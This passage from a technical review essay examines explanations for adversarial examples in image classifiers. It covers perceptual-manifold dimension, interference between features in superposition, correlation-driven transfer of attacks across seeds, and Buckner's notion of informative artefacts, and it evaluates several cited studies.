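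*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) considers the dimension of a network's categories rather than that of the data. It defines a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all images to which the network assigns that class with probability above 0.9, and relates the dimension of this set to accuracy under attack. A simplified calculation shows why the two might be connected. If the set were a flat subspace with $m$ of the $D$ input dimensions, a random point at distance 1 from the origin would typically be $\sqrt{1-m/D}$ away from it. With 3,072 pixel values, that distance is 0.997 for a 20-dimensional set but 0.15 for a 3,000-dimensional one. If a network's manifold for "cat" had nearly as many dimensions as the input space, a typical image would therefore be close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

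The 0.9 threshold complicates comparisons between networks. Standard networks often give images a probability of 0.95 or more, while robust networks give only 0.6 to 0.7 to CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly. A robust network's set would therefore leave out many ordinary images of the class, and part of any difference in dimension could come from this difference in confidence. The dimension also measures only how much room an attack has, not whether two networks' sets extend in the same directions.

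### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is an explanation of adversarial examples at the level of hidden layers. A layer with $d$ units can represent at most $d$ features in mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more, some directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others. This *interference* usually does little harm if each input contains only a few features, but an attacker can combine features in ways that natural inputs don't.

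Take three features, A, B and C, in a layer with two units, with the directions

$$v_A=\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad v_B=\big(\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad v_C=(1,0).$$

The layer multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds the results. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of this sum with that feature's direction. The directions for A and B have a dot product of −½ with each other, and C's direction has a dot product of ½ with each of them. Suppose the network ignores any reading below 0.15, to filter out ordinary interference.

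If an attacker raises A by 0.2, the reading for C rises by 0.1, which isn't enough to exceed the threshold. Raising B by 0.2 as well brings the reading for C to 0.2, above the threshold. A and B partly cancel each other, so their own readings are only 0.1. The network therefore detects only C, even though only A and B have changed. The layer's state is $(0.2,0)$, exactly what C alone would produce at a strength of 0.2, so later layers can't distinguish the two cases.

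The effect grows with the number of features. If $M$ features of equal length are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the most efficient combination of pushes raises one feature's reading $\sqrt{M/d}$ times as much as a push of the same total length on that feature alone. This factor is 1.22 for three features in two dimensions and 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

To turn this into an attack on a classifier, let A, B and C be the evidence for three classes, and let the network choose the class with the highest reading. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first circulated in 2025 under another title, derive the best perturbation for a linear network of this kind. To move from class $s$ to class $t$, it changes each feature $i$ in proportion to

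$$v_i\cdot(v_t-v_s).$$

An attack from A to C changes the features in proportion to −½ for A, 1 for B and ½ for C. The largest change is to B, which has nothing to do with either class. If the input starts with A at 1 and the others at 0, a step of 0.4 times these amounts gives A = 0.8, B = 0.4 and C = 0.2. The correct answer is still clearly A, but the readings are 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for C, so the network chooses C.

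### Evidence for superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects robustness in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying *sparsity*, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. Sparser features occur together less often, so the network can pack more of them into the layer. As superposition increased, small perturbations caused larger reconstruction errors.

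The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the network arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The arrangement evidently matters as well as the amount of superposition. It also matters in the three-feature example. If C pointed to $(-1,0)$ instead, the three directions would be 120° apart, and the best attack from A to C would leave B unchanged and succeed only once C was really as strong as A.

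Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse effect, that of adversarial training on superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in a comparison of two of the networks, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust one. Superposition and robustness therefore seem to affect each other in these small networks.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is less direct, because there is no known way to measure superposition in a ResNet18. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. At a given number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. However, the robust networks'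 activations may vary along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct. Stevinson and colleagues found that fewer directions can go with more interference, so low reconstruction error is not clear evidence of less superposition.

In the last stage of ResNet18, PGD also increased the average number of active features from 126 to 351. This would fit an attack that works by slightly changing many interfering features. But perturbed images produce unusual activations, and an autoencoder might need more features to represent unusual activations of any kind.

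Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. They think it might be the main one but acknowledge that they can't measure how much it contributes in real networks.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that adversarial training has this effect because it makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack into the same space. Elimadi used the same kind of small network, with 70 weak features and 30 strong ones that were 30 times larger. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, a network with standard training kept all 100 features.

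The result is clear, but the experiment's design made it almost inevitable. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or about 1 when features are active 10% of the time. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can easily erase or reverse it, and the network gains nothing by representing it. The networks also reconstruct their inputs without using labels, so "non-robust" here means only "small", whereas Ilyas and colleagues require a feature to predict the label. If the same thing happens in image classifiers, non-robust features and superposition are parts of one explanation, in which patterns in the data supply the features and limited space forces them to interfere.

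### When the data determine the geometry

In the three-feature example, a second network might place C at $(-1,0)$ only because it started from a different seed. On the perturbed input with A = 0.8, B = 0.4 and C = 0.2, its readings are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4, so it still outputs A and the attack fails to transfer. If the second network instead rotated all three directions together, the attack would still work, as in Gupta and colleagues' example of rotated coordinates. Transfer therefore requires networks to have matching angles between features, but not matching directions.

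To test what makes networks agree, Stevinson and colleagues trained linear networks with fewer hidden units than classes to find which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. Because they knew the rule defining the correct class, they could check that a perturbation hadn't changed the right answer. They varied only how often evidence for different classes occurred together, and compared 45 pairs of seeds in each condition.

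| Evidence for different classes | Feature arrangement across seeds | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Highly variable | 5% |
| Occurs together in fixed pairs | Paired features perpendicular, the rest free | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes on a ring tend to occur together | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |

The proposed reason is that interference does the most damage between features that often occur together, so training keeps those features apart. If every feature often occurs with others, few arrangements satisfy all the constraints, and different seeds lead to the same one. If the features are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the seed.

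This experiment is the best evidence that a geometric artefact can transfer. All three conditions involve superposition and attacks that exploit interference inside the network, but transfer ranges from almost none to almost complete, depending on correlations in the data. So we can't conclude from high transfer that an adversarial example is a feature of the data instead of an artefact of geometry. The two explanations conflict only if the geometry varies from seed to seed.

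The explanations in this section and the last imply different patterns of transfer:

| Source of the adversarial direction | New seed, same training images | New seed, fresh images from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover initial weights | Fails | Fails |
| Interference between independent features | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| Boundary tilted to fit mislabelled or atypical images | Can transfer | Fails |
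| Boundary tilted towards faint predictive patterns | Transfers | Transfers |
| Interference shaped by correlations in the data | Transfers | Transfers |

Only the geometric accounts in the first two rows predict that a perturbation fails on a retrained copy, so only they could explain the noise-dependent component and the adversarial bugs of Crawford and colleagues. No transfer test can distinguish the accounts in the last two rows, although in one the perturbation changes a pattern that predicts the label and in the other it may mostly change patterns that don't.

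Superposition could prevent the learning test of Ilyas and colleagues from separating those two. Suppose we raise A and B slightly in many images and label them all C. A new network that arranges its features as the first one does would learn to associate the state $(1,0)$ with the label C. An ordinary image of C produces the same state, so the network would classify it correctly, even though the perturbation contained no C. Gorton and Lewis offer a similar explanation, in which perturbations combine useful parts of the network that interfere with one another. That explanation works only if the new network develops the same interference while learning from the altered labels. The task designed by Stevinson and colleagues would be a good test of this, since the experimenter controls every feature and can leave evidence for the target class out of the perturbation.

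It is uncertain how far the result extends to image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on four image datasets, with a narrow layer before the final class scores. When this layer had two units for CIFAR-10's ten classes, interference between the class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of unrelated classes, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". With ten units, the correlation was only 0.16. The narrowest version classified 58.7% of unaltered test images correctly, so the effect is strongest in a rather unusual network.

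A network can also compress its representation without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in an ordinary transformer, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay should also shrink what remains of the initial weights, so increasing it may reduce seed-dependent vulnerability while increasing interference shared across seeds.

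The patterns of interference between classes were similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and related classes such as cats and dogs had similar directions. This agreement concerns only the last layer, and the earlier layers that a perturbation passes through first may differ much more between seeds. That would reconcile these results with the estimate from He and colleagues' experiments that training noise accounts for most of a ResNet18 perturbation's squared length.

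Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but explicitly do not claim that it is necessary. Their results from small networks support this, since 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples when the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes. Some of their other evidence is weaker than it appears. In the linear networks, PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction, but that direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which PGD would be expected to follow closely in any linear network.

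### Artefacts that carry information

Buckner defines an artefact as a systematic, reproducible pattern created by the interaction between an instrument and the world, which fits these cases. He argues that the debate over whether networks detect real patterns or noise leaves out this third possibility. For example, a train's horn seems to change pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. Someone who didn't know about the Doppler effect would wrongly conclude that the horn had changed, but someone who knew about it could use the change in pitch to estimate the train's speed.

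His closest mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot isn't in the signal, yet it reliably marks where the jump is. Whether it is useful depends on the purpose, since it could help to find the timing of a heartbeat but would be misleading about the voltage.

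By this definition, an adversarial direction can be an artefact and still predict the label, as the direction in Frei and colleagues' theorem does. Interference shaped by correlated features is similar, since it needs both the correlations and a layer with too few dimensions. Such artefacts need not be random or useless, and they may still transfer.

Buckner recognises that the definition is broad. He says artefacts are surprisingly hard to define, and that if they are *undesirable* patterns, the same pattern may count as one for some purposes and not for others. Every feature a network learns also depends on both the data and the processing, so the useful question is how the pattern would change if one of them changed. Buckner gives the example of the checkerboard texture in early computer-generated images, which researchers traced to a setting in the layers that enlarge the image. They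 reduced or removed the texture by changing how those layers worked.

To detect artefacts of unknown origin, he recommends triangulation, which means applying many different methods to the same data. A feature that appears with every method is less likely to be an artefact. He adds that this requires knowing what to vary. In the Gibbs phenomenon, for example, the overshoot appears however many waves the series contains, so exposing it would require approximating the signal in some other way. Tests across seeds and architectures have the same limitation if every network learns from the same labels by gradient descent and has to compress its features. To expose interference, an experiment could either give networks more room for their features or change which features occur together without changing how each relates to the label, and then measure whether the adversarial direction changes.
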